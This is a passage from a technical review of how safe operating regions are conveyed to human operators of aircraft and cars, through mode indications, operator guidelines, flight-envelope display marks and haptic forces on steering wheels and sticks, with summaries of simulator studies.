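The reduction is harder when there are several modes. Suppose a display has a single indication for "go-around, safe". Switching to manual would leave the aircraft safe in some of the states this indication covers, but only marginally or recoverably safe in others. The pilot would see the same indication and press the same button, yet get different results. To avoid this, Matni and Oishi divide the safe set of the go-around mode by the safety level each state would have in manual mode. Every combination of indication and button then has exactly one outcome. They then delete combinations that contain no states and merge conditions the pilot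 doesn't need to tell apart.

By this standard, the Nagoya crew needed to know before switching the autopilots off that manual flight would be only marginally safe and that an ordinary climb command would then endanger the aircraft. They also needed to know that no elevator input could restore full safety until someone trimmed the stabiliser back. The A300 had a stabiliser indicator and two trim wheels that turned as the stabiliser moved, all on the console between the pilots. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission noted that these were not always in view and that the cockpit was dark. Even a pilot who looked at them would have had to work out the consequences of the stabiliser's position.

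Reducing the system to a discrete model discards timing. In the double integrator, an operator who kept pushing too hard crossed the recoverably safe level in 0.12 seconds, but the discrete model does not include that duration. A designer who works only from the discrete model could create a warning that nobody has time to act on. Matni and Oishi specify what information a crew needs but not how to present it. No pilots took part in either study, so the evidence on whether such information helps comes from tests of actual cockpit displays.

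### The fewest restrictions a person must respect

Matni and Oishi's levels show the consequences of an input. A designer may instead want a short list of actions the operator must not take. Tumova and Dimarogonas (2015), in *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems*, look for the list that restricts the operator least in cases where the automation cannot guarantee safety on its own.

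In one example, an assembly task, a person joins part A to part B, or to a piece already made of B and C. A robot joins part C to B, or to a piece made of A and B. The two must never work on the same part B at once. The robot's software can keep the robot from reaching for a part that the person holds, but it cannot stop the person from reaching for a part that the robot holds. It is enough to tell the person not to reach for a part that the robot is holding. A stricter rule, which would allow the person to touch only single B parts and leave everything else to the robot, is unnecessary.

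To find such rules automatically, Tumova and Dimarogonas model the task as a game with a finite number of states, in which the automation and the person take turns and either may pass. The algorithm first finds the losing states by starting with the unsafe states and repeatedly adding every state from which all moves lead to a losing state, until none are left to add. The other states correspond to Matni and Oishi's helper set, since some combination of moves by both sides keeps the system safe. The basic guideline forbids the person from making any input that leads to a losing state. If the starting state is losing, no guideline can keep the system safe.

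The basic guideline is sufficient but not always the least restrictive. Tumova and Dimarogonas measure restriction by the average number of inputs forbidden per turn the person takes, over an infinite run. They assume that the automation acts to keep this average low and that the person, within the rules, makes the choices that raise it.

An extra rule can lower the average number of forbidden inputs per turn. Suppose a person has three options. The first leads to certain failure, the second to a routine in which one input is forbidden at every turn, and the third to a routine without restrictions. If the guideline forbids only the first option, the person may enter the restricted routine, where the average is one forbidden input per turn. If it also forbids the second, the person faces two restrictions once and none afterwards, so the long-run average falls to zero.

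Tumova and Dimarogonas call the ban on actions that make failure unavoidable "hard advice" and the additional ban "soft advice". The operator can safely ignore soft advice, but the software then switches to another guideline, which may be more restrictive. If the operator ignores hard advice, the system has to stop immediately, which is possible for a robot arm but not for an aircraft on approach.

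The measure is an imperfect guide to what people find restrictive. It counts every forbidden input equally, however much the person wants to use it. It is also unaffected by any restriction that eventually ends, even one that lasts for hours, because it is an average over an unlimited run. Finding the best guideline also takes a lot of computation, because the method compares every way of adding soft advice to the hard advice. Each additional input that a guideline could forbid doubles the number of combinations, so 30 such inputs give more than a billion.

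The largest assumption is that people will follow hard advice. A suitable guideline already existed at Nagoya. The FAA notes that the A300 flight manual cautioned against steering with the controls while the autopilot was engaged. But the manual also described the override as a protection against a malfunctioning autopilot. The Commission thought that pilots could read the manual as both recommending and prohibiting the override, and presumed that the crew had not properly understood it. Tumova and Dimarogonas leave the presentation of advice to others. They illustrate their method with small examples, had not yet implemented the algorithms, and tested no guidelines with people.

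### Adjusting the automation to a model of the operator

A designer can also leave the operator's behaviour as it is and change the automation. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) do this in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and software act together on a physical process). They start from a model of what the operator is likely to do and check whether the automation has enough options to keep the system safe. If it does not, the designer adds options, such as braking as well as warning, and repeats the check.

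The example is a simulated driver following another car on a single-lane road. The simulation is built on ACT-R, a psychological theory of how people perceive, decide and act. The driver observes the time gap to the car ahead and chooses an acceleration. This simulation is too complex for the safety check, so a learning algorithm replaces it with a much smaller model. The algorithm presents sequences of time gaps, records the responses, and treats two histories as the same state if the driver responds identically to everything that follows them. It then tests the model on random sequences and corrects it whenever its predictions are wrong. With four possible levels of time gap, the resulting model has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and level.

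Hajnorouzi and colleagues combine this driver model with the two cars, errors in the measured gap, and a controller that can accept the driver's acceleration, give a hint or brake. UPPAAL, a program that solves games involving time, found a strategy that keeps the following car behind the other one until it reaches its destination, regardless of the driver model's behaviour and the sensor errors. In one step of a sample run, the driver model produced an acceleration of 2 and the controller imposed −1, a conflict that the designer can study before any car is built.

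The same approach could have exposed the problem in the A300 if the simulated pilot had kept pushing against the autopilot. The search would have found no safe strategy with the rules for trimming fixed. The designer would have had to add an option, such as disconnecting the autopilot after a strong push, the change Airbus offered in 1993.

The guarantee covers only the behaviour in the learned model, whereas Matni and Oishi's safe level covers every input up to a limit. Its narrower scope can make a safe strategy easier to find. But the learned driver always responds the same way to the same sequence of gaps, while real drivers differ from one another and from day to day. The search also assumes that the controller can observe the driver's mental state, which the researchers call unrealistic. In practice, a car would have to infer it from signs such as gaze direction.

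Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose running each strategy against the full simulation to catch errors in the small model, and using any failure to improve that model. They had not yet applied this step in the driving example and cannot guarantee that the repeated corrections would end. No human drivers took part, and they call for trials with real drivers to find out whether the strategies still work.

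## Showing the safe set on a display

A designer can keep the safe set continuous and draw part of its boundary on instruments the operator already reads, rather than reducing the set to a few named conditions, as Matni and Oishi did. An instrument scale shows only one coordinate and a map shows two, so the designer has to leave out most of the set, which can mislead the operator.

### What a single mark can hide

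The safe set of the car moving toward a wall has only two coordinates, gap and speed, but a speedometer can show just one. One solution is to show a slice of the set, which fixes the other coordinates at their present values. The speedometer mark at 21.9 m/s for a gap of 40 m is the edge of such a slice, and it drops as the gap shrinks. A driver who starts at that gap and holds 20 m/s is 20 m from the wall one second later, where the limit is 15.5 m/s, so the car is now above the limit even though its speed hasn't changed.

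A projection drops a coordinate instead of fixing it. If it drops speed, the display shows a gap as safe when the car would be safe there at one or more speeds. A stationary car is safe at any distance from the wall, so every gap looks safe, including 25 m, which is unsafe at 20 m/s. A designer can prevent this error by showing a gap as safe only if the car would be safe there at every speed it might have. For speeds up to 30 m/s, the gap must be at least 75 m, so the display would needlessly warn a driver travelling at 5 m/s with 50 m of clear road ahead.

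Showing several slices side by side can also mislead, because the limit marked on each slice holds only while the other coordinate stays fixed. At a gap of 40 m and a speed of 20 m/s, one slice would mark a maximum speed of 21.9 m/s and another a minimum gap of 33.3 m. A speed of 21.5 m/s and a gap of 34 m are each within the marked limit, but the combination is unsafe because stopping from 21.5 m/s takes 38.5 m.

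A mark on the display shows the boundary, but the operator must still judge how close it is, and that margin can be measured in distance, speed or time. At 40 m and 20 m/s, the car can lose 6.7 m of gap, gain 1.9 m/s of speed, or go a third of a second without braking before it reaches the boundary. Time is the most useful measure because it shows whether a person could still react. Some displays therefore also draw the states that the machine can reach within the next few seconds.

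The designer must also choose whether the display shows states or commands. Under the control barrier function described earlier, the car at 40 m and 20 m/s must already brake at 4 m/s² or more. A driver who sees a mark at 21.9 m/s on the speedometer could conclude that no action is needed yet. A mark on a scale of braking force would show the required braking directly.

### Manoeuvring limits on the primary flight display

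Researchers at NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a display of this kind for aircraft that ice or a fault has changed. Airliners normally take the speed limits they display from stored tables, which do not account for ice on the wings or a jammed stabiliser. Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues, in *On-Line Safe Flight Envelope Determination for Impaired Aircraft*, describe software that recalculates the limits in flight, in four steps:

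1. Estimate the aircraft's present lift, drag and pitching characteristics from its sensor readings.
2. Find the combinations of airspeed and flight-path angle at which the aircraft can fly steadily, called the trim envelope.
3. Compute which other combinations the aircraft can reach from steady flight, and from which it can return, within five seconds.
4. Read off the limits at the aircraft's present state and draw them on the instruments.

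The second step takes two short calculations for each combination. The software solves for the angle of attack at which lift balances weight, then for the thrust that balances drag and, in a climb, part of the weight. It keeps the combination if the wing does not stall at that angle and the engines can deliver the thrust. Lombaerts and colleagues model a 120-tonne jet set up for landing. Level flight at 60 m/s takes an angle of attack of 9.3° and about 171,000 N of thrust. The wing stalls at 14.5° and the engines can supply 411,000 N, so the software keeps this combination. At 50 m/s the wing would need an angle of 17.8°, so the software rejects that combination.

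The third step uses reachability analysis. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the aircraft can get back to steady flight. This set is closest to the safe set as defined here, because an aircraft that gets back to steady flight can remain in it. The forward reachable set contains the states that the aircraft can get to from steady flight. Lombaerts and colleagues call the overlap of the two sets the safe manoeuvring envelope. They treat errors in the estimated characteristics as an opponent, as in the calculations with a disturbance. The result is cautious because the five-second horizon excludes states from which recovery would take longer.

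A full aircraft model has nine state variables, too many to compute the safe set on a grid. In *Safe maneuvering envelope estimation based on a physical approach*, Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues avoid this problem by separating fast motions from slow ones. An aircraft changes its angle of attack much faster than its speed or flight path, so the calculation treats angle of attack, bank and thrust as inputs that the pilot can set instantly. That leaves two coordinates, airspeed and flight-path angle. The assumption of instant control is most doubtful for thrust, because a jet engine at idle can take several seconds to reach full power.

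The results appear on the primary flight display, the screen directly in front of each pilot that shows the artificial horizon. Its airspeed scale is on the left and its vertical-speed scale is on the right.

| Mark | What it means for the pilot | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Red, airspeed scale | The aircraft would stall or exceed its maximum speed | Steady flight |
| Amber, low airspeeds | Too slow to bank 35° without stalling | Balance of lift and weight |
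| Amber, high airspeeds | Too fast to extend the flaps to the next setting | Steady flight with those flaps |
| Amber, vertical-speed scale | The aircraft gains speed even at idle, or loses it even at full thrust | Steady flight |
| Red, vertical-speed scale | The aircraft cannot return to steady flight within five seconds | Reachability |
| Red, bank scale | The aircraft would stall in the turn | Balance of lift and weight |

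Only the red marks on the vertical-speed scale depend on the reachability calculation. The other marks come from simpler estimates of where steady flight is possible, and this difference matters when using the pilot tests to evaluate computed safe sets.

The airspeed limits on the display hold only at the present flight-path angle, and the vertical-speed limits only at the present airspeed. When the aircraft is descending or climbing so steeply that no steady speed exists, there are no limits to draw. The software then finds the nearest point to the aircraft's state in a rectangle inside the trim envelope and shows the limits for that point. The pilot therefore sees plausible marks for a state that the aircraft is not in.

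The calculation for ice shows how far a stored table can be wrong. Lombaerts and colleagues cut lift by 20%, raised drag by 20% and lowered the stall angle from 14.5° to 8°. The lowest speed for steady level flight rose from about 53 to 70 m/s. The loss of lift also limits turns, since a banked wing spends part of its lift on turning. The steepest bank φ follows from

cos φ = W / (L cos γ)

where W is the weight, L the greatest lift available at that speed and γ the flight-path angle. At 59 m/s the aircraft can bank 35° with clean wings. With 20% less lift it can hardly bank at all, even if the stall angle stays the same.

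### Ten airline crews in the simulator

In *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues tested the display with 20 airline pilots, who flew as ten crews in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged 14,700 flight hours. Each crew flew with both the conventional and the new displays, and half the crews started with the new ones. On a laptop, the software took about 0.1 seconds to estimate the aircraft's characteristics and the trim envelope, and about 2 seconds for the reachability step. The limits included a margin of 2° before the stall angle and 1° before the elevator reached its stop.

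In the icing scenario, the crews had to slow down in stages during the descent, partly while turning. With conventional displays, six of the ten crews went past the actual limits, including the margin, without knowing it. With the new displays, the crews extended the flaps at higher speeds, which lowers the stall speed, and kept a significantly larger margin on average.

The other scenario resembled Nagoya. The stabiliser was stuck in a position that pushed the nose up, and air traffic control ordered a go-around. Speed and thrust during the go-around would push the nose up further. In level flight, this fault lowers the aircraft's maximum speed from 180 to 100 m/s, because above 100 m/s the elevator can no longer hold the nose down. With the new displays, the crews climbed less steeply on average. Six crews kept a larger margin before the elevator reached its limit, three kept a smaller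 one, and one kept nearly the same margin.

The marks were also a poor guide to the danger in this scenario. The elevator sometimes reached its limit while speed and climb rate were within theirs, and sometimes had travel left when they were not. Lombaerts and colleagues suggest that the limits assumed the thrust and angle of attack of steady flight, while a go-around changes both quickly. This is an example of the hidden-variable problem, since the pilots watched speed and climb rate while the elevator was about to run out of travel. Because of this mismatch, the researchers left the speed and climb margins out of their statistics.

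When a stuck stabiliser lowered the maximum speed, few pilots understood why, and one crew blamed a software error. The researchers had not explained the scenarios beforehand because they wanted to see whether the marks were intuitive. The marks were largely intuitive for icing, perhaps because every pilot learns that ice raises the stall speed, whereas the effect of a stuck stabiliser on maximum speed is much less familiar.

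The study cannot isolate the effect of the limits because the new displays also included a prediction of the flight path over the next five minutes and alerts up to 45 seconds before the aircraft would cross a limit. Either could have prompted a crew to extend the flaps earlier. The pilots rated the airspeed limits as the most useful part of the envelope display, followed by the bank limits, with the vertical-speed limits last. The reachability marks were on the vertical-speed scale. The clearest benefit was in icing, and it involved stall limits that do not require a reachability calculation.

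A separate NASA project on icing also estimated limits without reachability analysis. *Envelope Protection for In-Flight Ice Contamination* (Gingras, Barnhart and colleagues, 2010) describes its system, ICEPro, which combined prior data on the aircraft with aerodynamic estimates made in flight. *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection* (Ranaudo, 2011) reports a test in which twenty-nine pilots flew the same approach and missed approach in a simulator with severe icing, one group with ICEPro's cues and alerts and the other without. The group with cues had fewer potentially hazardous upsets and, once an upset had begun, less exposure to loss of control. Workload did not measurably change, although the pilots said the cues greatly improved their awareness. Only the ICEPro displays differed between the groups, so this test gives more direct evidence than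 the NASA and DLR study that showing current limits helps in icing.

### A reachable region on the map

In *Aviate, Navigate*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Rijndorp (2016) compared low-level limits with a preview of where the aircraft could go. The thesis starts from El Al Flight 1862, a Boeing 747 freighter that lost both right-hand engines after leaving Amsterdam in 1992. The crew had to turn the control wheel by up to 60 of its 80 degrees to fly straight, which left little for rolling further in that direction. They struggled with the aircraft for about eight minutes before it crashed into an apartment building. Rijndorp argues that such a crew needs to know which turns and runways are still within reach, but has no instrument that shows this.

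Rijndorp added several symbols to the primary flight display. A bar showed how fast the aircraft could roll to each side, an arrow inside it showed the current roll rate, and triangles showed the bank angles the aircraft could reach in ten seconds. A roll-out indicator marked the bank angle the aircraft would still reach if the pilot immediately applied full opposite control. This is like the car's braking distance, with bank angle in place of the gap and roll rate in place of speed. If the indicator lies beyond the bank limit, the pilot can no longer avoid exceeding the limit.

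A new shaded region on the navigation display, a map seen from above, covered every position the aircraft could reach in the next 60 seconds. Curves inside the region showed turns at different bank angles. A pilot lining up with a runway could see which turn would meet its centreline and when to start it. The software found the region by simulating turns from the aircraft's present state, a simple forward reachability calculation whose only safety limit was the maximum bank angle.

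Nine pilots each flew six runs in a fixed simulator, covering two levels of damage and three displays: a conventional one, one with the symbols on the primary flight display, and one with both those symbols and the map region. They had to turn onto the localiser, the radio beam that marks a runway's centreline. In one direction, the aircraft could roll at no more than 1.41° per second with moderate damage and 0.70° per second with severe damage. Rijndorp considered a direct approach with two turns the better decision because damage can get worse with time.

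In the severe case, many pilots without the map region first flew away from the runway to gain room, while only one pilot with it did so. The type of display had a significant overall effect on this choice (p = 0.015), but no pairwise comparison was significant after correction for multiple tests. The time to complete the approach in the severe case also differed between displays. After correction, only the difference between the conventional display and the augmented primary flight display was significant, so the test does not show that the map region saved time.

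The display had no significant effect on most other measures, including runway choice, highest roll rate, accuracy on reaching the glide slope and workload (p = 0.075). Accuracy tended to be best with the conventional display, because pilots who took a longer route had more time to line up.

The pilots found the map region the most useful addition, and many said they barely looked at the primary flight display while the region was shown. On that display, they relied somewhat on the bar for attainable roll rates but made little use of the other symbols, including the roll-out indicator. No pilot exceeded the bank limit in any measured run, so the indicator was never needed.

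In the journal version, *Aviate, Navigate*, Borst, van Paassen and colleagues (2021) conclude more firmly that the changes to the primary flight display generally brought no significant improvement. The map region generally did in severe failures, with better decisions and lower workload on some occasions. They too call for a larger and more realistic study. The software had exact information about the damage, the altitude was fixed and there was no wind. Nobody tested the map region without the other symbols.

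### Which marks changed what pilots did

The successful marks all concerned a decision that the pilot already had to make. Crews in icing were going to extend the flaps anyway, and the marks showed that they should do it sooner. Pilots approaching the localiser had to choose a turn, and the map showed the result of each one. A limit on roll rate contains much of the same information, but the pilot has to convert it into a bank angle, then a heading and then a position. Rijndorp's map did this conversion, and it helped most where the damage made the conversion hard.

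Showing pilots a limit can also lead them to fly closer to it. With moderate damage, Rijndorp's pilots tended to manoeuvre more aggressively when they could see the reachable region, approaching the localiser at a steeper angle. Rijndorp suggests that flying near a known limit may be safer than flying further from an unknown one. That holds only if the limit is accurate, and he expects estimates for a real damaged aircraft to be much less certain than those in his experiment.

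Showing a second, more cautious limit can counter this effect. In *Design and Evaluation of Vertical Situation Display Reflecting Aircraft Configuration Changes*, van Geel, Borst and colleagues (2025) tested a side view of the flight path with 16 pilots in a simulated business jet. An outline showed the speeds and climb rates that the aircraft could sustain, and dashed outlines showed how these would change with different flap or landing gear settings. These limits come from ordinary performance data, without reachability analysis. An orange area covered speeds below the recommended final approach speed, which is 1.3 times the stall speed plus a correction, so a pilot who entered it was still well clear of a stall.

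Pilots treated the edge of the orange area as a line to stay above. In normal runs, 11 of the 16 never dropped below it, and the average time spent below it fell significantly. They also tracked their target speeds less accurately, partly because the target at the start of the go-around was the edge and they kept a little above it. Altitude tracking, control activity and workload did not differ significantly. Pilots seemed to notice stuck flaps or landing gear sooner, but that difference was not significant either.

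### Showing commands as well as states

The displays described so far leave the pilot in control. When software can change the pilot's command, showing limits on speed or bank is no longer enough. In a NASA simulation of severe wind shear, the protection system lowered the nose to prevent a stall. The pilot had only conventional instruments, did not know that the system had intervened, and felt that he had "lost control" of the aircraft.

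*Flight Envelope Information-Augmented Display for Enhanced Pilot Situation Awareness*, by Ackerman, Seefeldt and colleagues, describes a display that adds a square next to the primary flight display. The square represents every possible position of the pitch and roll controls, and a light grey box inside it contains the commands that will keep the aircraft within its limits. A blue marker shows the pilot's command, and a green one shows the command that the system actually sends. The markers coincide unless the pilot's command is unsafe and the system changes it. The box shrinks as the aircraft approaches a limit and can shrink to a single point, leaving only one safe command. Similar scales cover the rudder and the engines.

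Ackerman and colleagues also draw limits on the ordinary instruments, because neither display can replace the other. They give the example of a pilot in a 30° bank who suddenly pulls up and rolls further. Every flight parameter is still within its limits, but the system predicts that the command would exceed them and reduces it. On the primary flight display, the aircraft would seem not to respond, while the separated markers show that the system has intervened. Conversely, an aircraft can be exactly at a limit without any intervention if the pilot's command keeps it there. An unexpected force on the stick can be similarly puzzling. In *Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications*, de Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues developed symbols to explain such forces.

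The limits in this design come from predefined ranges for quantities such as angle of attack, bank and load, not from reachability analysis. The system tightens or relaxes these ranges with the flight condition and works out which commands would exceed them. A computed safe set could drive the same display, because requiring that the value function not fall too fast also divides commands into permitted and forbidden ones.

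The system can also run in an advisory mode that never changes the pilot's command. If the command is unsafe, a red halo appears around the blue marker, and the green marker shows the nearest safe alternative. In early simulations, following the green marker brought the aircraft back to a safe state. Ackerman and colleagues had planned but not yet run a test with pilots, so it was not yet known whether a pilot in a real upset would look at the square, understand it and follow the marker in time.

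## Conveying the safe set through the steering wheel or stick

Operators can feel a force on the wheel or stick wherever they are looking, whereas a mark on a display helps only if they look at it. The force also acts on the control they have to move. Engineers call this haptic shared control because the automation communicates by touch. But a force has only a strength and a direction, so it conveys very little of the safe set, and the operator has to work out what it means.

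### From margin to force

Suppose the car moving toward the wall has a motor that can push back against the accelerator pedal. The designer must decide what to measure, when the force starts, how fast it grows and where it stops growing. The value function V is a better measure than the gap, because it already subtracts the braking distance. The pedal could push back with a force of

F = k(V₀ − V)

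whenever V is below a threshold V₀. With V₀ = 20 m and k = 2 newtons per metre, a driver at 20 m/s first feels the force at a gap of 53.3 m. It reaches 26.7 N at 40 m and 40 N at the boundary, 33.3 m from the wall. At 10 m/s it starts at 28.3 m.

With this rule, a driver who holds 20 m/s has one second between the first push and the boundary, while a driver at 10 m/s has two seconds. To give both the same time, the designer can divide V by the speed and start the force when the result falls below one second. The slower driver then feels no force until 18.3 m.

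If the resisting force on the accelerator pedal is capped at 40 N, the driver can press through it and cross the boundary on purpose, whereas a force that keeps growing eventually locks the pedal. Even a locked accelerator cannot brake the car. The method suits a steering wheel or control stick better because the operator can make the correction with the same control that applies the force.

### Which wheels the driver feels

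In most cars, a steering column connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. A steering-assist motor adds its torque to the driver's, so the driver and motor act on each other through the column. If the motor applies 3 N·m to the left and the driver applies 5 N·m to the right, the driver overpowers the motor by 2 N·m.

Steer-by-wire removes the mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the front wheels. Motors turn the front wheels, and a separate motor produces the force that the driver feels. The automation can therefore steer left while the driver holds the steering wheel straight, and the designer decides what the driver feels when this happens.

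*The Virtual Wheel Concept for Supportive Steering Feedback During Active Steering Interventions* (Balachandran, Erlien and Gerdes, 2014) shows that reproducing the force from the real front wheels at the steering wheel can work against the automation. If a driver drifts left toward an obstacle and the automation turns the front wheels to the right, the tyres push the front wheels back toward the left. The reproduced force then turns the driver's hands left too, toward the obstacle.

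The solution is to calculate the force for a virtual front wheel that has followed the driver's hands. Since the driver has steered left, this wheel pushes back to the right, in the same direction as the correction. When the automation is not intervening, both methods give the same force.

Balachandran and colleagues tried both methods in a steer-by-wire car at Stanford University. A driver steered toward the left edge of the road three times with each method, and the automation steered away each time. The force from the real wheels pulled the driver toward the edge, while that from the virtual wheel pushed the driver away. The test confirms the direction of each force, but the driver was expecting it. The paper cites earlier research in which drivers responded to a steering torque in opposite ways.

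### Feeling a correction before it happens

Automation that steers early can do so gently, but it often interferes with drivers who would have avoided the obstacle themselves. Waiting leaves the driver in control for longer but makes the correction abrupt. *Creating Predictive Haptic Feedback For Obstacle Avoidance Using a Model Predictive Control (MPC) Framework* (Balachandran, Brown and colleagues, 2015) describes automation that leaves the front wheels to the driver for as long as possible, but applies a force to the steering wheel early so that the driver feels the correction coming.

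The design uses model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The Stanford controller does this 100 times per second:

1. It predicts the car's motion over 30 time steps, which covered about four seconds in the 2014 version.
2. It searches for a steering plan that stays close to the driver's present command, avoids abrupt changes and keeps the car within its safe limits.
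3. It applies the first step of the plan to the front wheels. If the driver's command is safe, this step is nearly the same as that command.
4. It compares a later step of the plan with the driver's steering and converts the difference into a torque on the steering wheel.

The controller uses two kinds of limit. The first keeps the car clear of obstacles and road edges, with a margin. It is only a constraint set, so the controller has to check the whole planned path against it. The second is a safe set that limits how fast the car turns and how far it slides sideways. Because the controller may exceed either limit at a penalty, it always finds a plan, but the method does not guarantee safety.

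The torque in the fourth step is

τ = K(δₖ − δ_driver)

where δ_driver is the driver's steering angle, δₖ is the planned angle k steps ahead, and K sets the strength. If the driver's present steering is safe for the whole planning period, the two angles agree and the driver feels no extra torque.

In a simulation, the driver holds the wheel straight while the car approaches an obstacle. At first, only the last steps of the plan differ from the driver's steering. As the car gets closer, earlier steps differ too, and the automation starts to steer when the difference reaches step 0. A torque based on step 0 would begin only then, so basing it on a later step, such as step 8, makes it begin sooner. But later steps change more each time the controller replans, so the torque also fluctuates more. Balachandran and colleagues found that basing the torque on a step k between 4 and 10 made it begin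 early without too much fluctuation.

The test used a two-lane track where obstacles could appear suddenly in the right lane. Cruise control held the car at 7 m/s, so the driver could avoid them only by steering. The car had advance data on which obstacle would appear, as if from sensors that work through fog. With k = 10, the driver felt the force about 3.5 seconds before a possible collision, while the obstacle was still hidden.

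The paper shows one run with the force and one without, both by the same driver. With the force, the driver turned earlier, steered less sharply and made fewer corrections, and the car moved more smoothly. But the force gave the driver information missing from the other run, so an early sound or light might have helped as much. The researchers call the data preliminary.

*Predictive Haptic Driver Support Near Vehicle's Handling Limits* (Dokurno, 2023) tested a similar idea with 32 people in a driving simulator. The system predicted when the car would start to run wide in a bend and applied a force only if the driver's steering was unsafe. With this support, drivers strayed significantly less from their lane.

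### Showing pilots what the force means

A pilot may feel the stick stiffen because the aircraft is too slow, too fast or banked too far. In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, de Rooij (2019) explains that pilots in earlier experiments could not always tell what such forces meant and were less willing to accept them. In *Supplementing Haptic Feedback Through the Visual Display of Flight Envelope Boundaries*, de Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) kept the forces and added symbols to explain them.

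The forces depend on preset limits rather than reachability analysis. These limits cover speed, bank, angle of attack and load factor (lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight). Protection limits, which are stricter than the actual limits, should leave the pilot enough time to turn back. For example, the protection limit for speed is 20 knots below the maximum.

| Situation | What the pilot feels |
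|---|---|
| The aircraft crosses a protection limit | A single tick in the stick |
| The pilot keeps steering outward | Growing stiffness in that direction |
| The aircraft is too slow to recover with the stick centred | The stick's resting position moves forward, which lowers the nose |
| The aircraft is close to a stall | The stick shakes |
| The aircraft is too fast | The resting position moves back, which raises the nose |

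On the display, a yellow line marks each protection limit and a red line marks the actual limit. A bar beside the lines thickens as the stick stiffens, and its position shows which way to steer, except on the speed scale. There, the bar grows at the top when the aircraft is too fast, which could suggest lowering the nose when the pilot should raise it.

Fifteen Airbus pilots and one simulator instructor each flew twelve approaches in a simulator without motion, six with the standard display and six with the new one. Each approach led to a windshear encounter, a late change of runway or a go-around. The stick forces were on in every run, so the experiment tested only the symbols. The researchers measured how long the aircraft spent beyond each limit, how well the pilots flew, how much they moved the stick and how hard they found the task.

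The new display did not significantly change flying performance, stick movement or workload. During the approach, pilots using it spent significantly less time beyond the protection limits for bank and speed, but these were stricter than the limits pilots normally respect. The researchers had lowered the bank limit from 33° to 15° so that pilots would reach it, and airliners with their flaps extended often fly within 20 knots of their maximum speed. Pilots did not spend significantly less time beyond the angle-of-attack limit in windshear, where a stall was a real danger.

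Most pilots preferred the new display, and 11 of the 16 felt they were missing less of the essential information in windshear. With the standard display, many had felt ticks they could not explain, because it did not show the speed protection limit.

Two pilots stalled and crashed in windshear, both while using the new display. One said he had followed the angle-of-attack symbol instead of the standard procedure, which starts by raising the nose to 17.5°. The researchers left these flights out of the main analysis and had the pilots repeat them, so the averages omit the worst results with the new display. Two crashes are too few to show that the display caused them, but de Rooij and colleagues suggest limiting how far the symbol lets a pilot raise the nose.

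The stick forces did not prevent every dangerous input either. On two flights the pilot pulled the stick fully back, and the angle of attack reached up to 29°. One of these pilots mistakenly thought the aircraft's normal automatic protections were active.

### Forces that follow a path

In another Delft experiment, the force guided drivers along a preferred path. For *Complementing Haptic Shared Control with visual feedback for obstacle avoidance*, Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues (2019) recorded several drives along a simulated road, including the swerves around obstacles, and averaged them into a reference path. A motor turned the steering wheel to keep the car near this path. A driver who left the path could feel a force even when the new course was safe.

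The researchers also drew curves on the road ahead. One showed where the car would go if it kept turning at its current rate, and two outer curves showed the sharpest possible turns to the left and right. A curve turned red if following it would take the car off the road within 0.9 seconds. The picture showed the car's physical limits and the road edges, but not the path the motor was following.

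Twenty-six people drove at a fixed 24 m/s with no support, with the picture, with the force, and with both. Obstacles appeared in their lane, some only 1.85 seconds ahead. The table gives averages for these urgent cases, except the last row, which covers straight sections without obstacles.

| Measure | No support | Picture | Force | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the obstacle | 1.13 m | 0.99 m | 1.35 m | 1.26 m |
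| Variation in each driver's gap | 0.22 m | 0.31 m | 0.17 m | 0.17 m |
| Gap to the far road edge | 1.48 m | 1.62 m | 1.26 m | 1.34 m |
| Steering reversals per second | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

With the force, drivers moved out of the obstacle's way about 0.05 seconds sooner than with no support and passed it with more room, but they also came closer to the far edge of the road. Adding the picture to the force significantly reduced the gap to the obstacle, contrary to the researchers' expectations. It also nearly halved the number of steering reversals on empty straights. Nobody hit an obstacle in any condition, so the experiment cannot show which form of support was safest.

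In *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, the thesis behind the paper, Vreugdenhil (2019) also measured how often driver and motor worked against each other. In the urgent cases, they pushed the wheel in opposite directions 49% of the time with the force alone and 51% with the picture added, while the work they did against each other fell by about 4%. Both changes were significant but small. Opposing torques do not always mean that driver and automation have different goals, since the driver may be steadying the wheel after a strong push.

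Drivers gave the combination the highest average acceptance score, 8.2 out of 10, but the difference from the force alone, at 7.6, was not significant. Some said the picture drew their attention away from the distant road. Vreugdenhil and colleagues suggest adding a curve that shows the automation's planned path, so that drivers can see why the wheel is turning.

### When a force resolves a conflict and when it creates one

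A force can resolve a conflict when the automation has information that the operator lacks and the force points toward the solution. In the Stanford test, for example, the driver would have continued straight toward a hidden obstacle, but the force prompted a turn before the automation had to intervene.

A path-following force can oppose the driver even when there is no danger. If the reference path passes an obstacle with 1.4 m to spare and the driver prefers 1 m, the motor pushes the driver away from the obstacle, although both paths are safe. A force based on a safe set would resist the driver only near the set's boundary, so it would be zero on both paths if neither came close to it.

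The Stanford method falls between the two. Its force starts only when the driver's present steering would break a safe limit, but it then pushes toward one plan. If a driver could pass an obstacle on either side, the controller might plan to go left while the driver was about to go right. None of these experiments calculated its forces from a value function. Doing so would not remove the problem, because a value function has no single slope where both sides are equally good.

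A force based on a safe set can also start too soon. The pilots at Delft found the ticks annoying when they banked at angles they considered normal. In the car example, a driver who holds 20 m/s and usually brakes 40 m from the wall would feel an unwanted force for two thirds of a second. Starting the force at 40 m would avoid this, but a driver who had not noticed the wall would then have only a third of a second to react before reaching the boundary.

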